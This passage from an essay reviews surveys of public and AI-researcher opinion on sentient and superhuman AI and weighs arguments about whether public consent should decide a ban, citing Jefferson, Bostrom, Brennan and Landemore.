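Many people evidently also object to AI that has feelings, whether or not it is more capable than humans. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 supplement, 69% of those with an opinion supported banning sentient AI, compared with 63% who supported banning smarter-than-human AI. An AI with the mind of a mouse would count as sentient without surpassing anyone.

In the same supplement, a majority supported banning AI-enhanced humans. This fits a wish to keep humans and machines distinct better than a wish to stay ahead of machines, since enhancement might help people keep up.

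Some supporters of a ban may be thinking of the machines' welfare, since the surest way to avoid mistreating a sentient AI is not to build it. In the institute's main 2023 survey, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). In the supplement, 68% agreed that if a large language model developed the capacity to suffer, people must make sure not to cause it unnecessary suffering.

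*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 825 American adults, recruited through Prolific, and 582 AI researchers who had published in leading outlets, in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a first-person view of the world, with perceptions and feelings. The table gives the main results, leaving out people who were neutral or didn't know.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree / disagree (%) | AI researchers: agree / disagree (%) |
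|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | 41 / 31 | 17 / 59 |
| Governments should ban it | 31 / 41 | 15 / 66 |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 59 / 14 | 46 / 25 |
| It could behave more morally towards humanity | 38 / 24 | 31 / 34 |
| It should be accountable for its actions | 77 / 10 | 74 / 13 |
| It should be free to act outside others' control | 33 / 51 | 29 / 57 |

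Danger is an obvious reason for the public's reluctance, since 59% thought feelings would make AI more dangerous, but it may not be the only one. Most people would hold an AI with feelings responsible for its conduct, while only a third would let it act freely. Giving a being duties without freedom comes close to insisting that it stay subordinate, even after granting that it has an inner life. Similarly, 70% of the voters polled in February 2026 agreed that AI should not have legal personhood and that developers should not design systems that would deserve it.

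The researchers write that they cannot separate concern for humans from concern for AI systems or from broader moral attitudes. The public also worries less about AI sentience than about some other risks. In the data from *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey, 53% chose one of the top three of seven levels of concern about robots becoming sentient. The average was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for both AI's influence on elections and being manipulated into giving up information.

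The first two rows of the table suggest that fewer people want an unconditional legal ban on superhuman AI than say it should never be built. About 41% of the public thought developers should never build AI with subjective experience, while about 31% thought governments should ban it. If the same ratio held for superhuman AI, 30% would say "never" but only about 23% would want a ban (30 × 31 ÷ 41). This is only an illustration, because the technologies and samples differ.

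### Whether the public's consent should decide

The 2025 statement would require "strong public buy-in" as well as proof of safety before the prohibition is lifted. A public that did not want to be surpassed by AI could therefore keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, even if the technology were shown to be safe.

In Hardin's announcement, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, argues that the developers never asked humanity for permission and that people found their plans unacceptable when his institute asked. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential AI researchers, wants the public to have a much stronger say in decisions that will shape its future, according to the same announcement. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas for the principle behind both statements, that decisions affecting the public should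 include the people affected. This principle applies especially to superhuman AI, because nobody could opt out of the consequences and expertise in computing does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk everybody else should bear.

People close to the technology may also be bad at guessing what the public wants. Before the Sentience Institute's 2021 survey, the median forecaster expected 24% support for a ban on sentient AI, but the survey found 58%.

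An obvious objection is that such opinions are uninformed. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) traces political legitimacy to *informed* consent and points out that people cannot commit to something they do not understand. The passage warns against replacing votes with opaque AI systems, but it applies equally to a respondent who has just read one paragraph about superhuman AI. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan makes the stronger claim that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently. Public First's report on an American poll makes the milder point that voters choose officials to represent their will, but also to make informed decisions in their long-term interests.

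If people know little about superhuman AI, that is a stronger reason to discount their support than their opposition. A doctor needs a patient's informed consent to operate, and normally does not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the patient does not understand the procedure. Similarly, if people understand too little to accept the risks of superhuman AI, that does not give developers permission to impose them. The comparison is imperfect because a patient who refuses surgery decides only for themselves, while a majority that refuses superhuman AI also decides for the 16% of adults who are ready to go ahead.

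Better information probably would not reverse the majority either, since respondents who scored high on AI knowledge were more opposed to superhuman AI than those who scored low. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore defends public judgment more generally, arguing that a group of people who think differently and deliberate together will outperform individual experts, however capable. But respondents to an online poll answer alone and in a hurry, so her argument supports convening citizens' assemblies on superhuman AI and giving their conclusions more weight than a poll's.

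The public defers to experts on some questions about AI. When asked whose opinions should count in determining whether an AI has subjective experience, 78% of adults in the 2024 survey rated technical AI experts very or extremely important, while 45% rated the public that highly. Deference makes sense there because the question is one of fact. But in February 2026, 66% of voters agreed that decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life should require democratic support, while 10% disagreed and 24% were not sure.

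Another objection is that people alive today have no right to decide the matter for later generations. Thomas Jefferson made the classic case in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. A permanent ban on superhuman AI would clearly be the kind of law he opposed. Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that delaying advanced technology could prevent an immense number of people from ever living, if that technology would otherwise let civilisation spread into space.

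Both arguments are weaker against a conditional ban. Later generations can repeal a ban, but they may be unable to undo the creation of a superhuman system that has escaped control. Jefferson's principle is therefore at least as much a reason not to build one yet. Bostrom himself concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would prevent only some. In the February poll, 72% agreed that AI development must not severely limit humanity's options or irreversibly reduce its agency over the future.

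People alive now may have the strongest complaint against a conditional ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out how a worldwide ban could work, acknowledges that it might delay the technology for decades. Someone with an incurable disease could die before the ban is lifted, even if superhuman AI would have found a cure in time.
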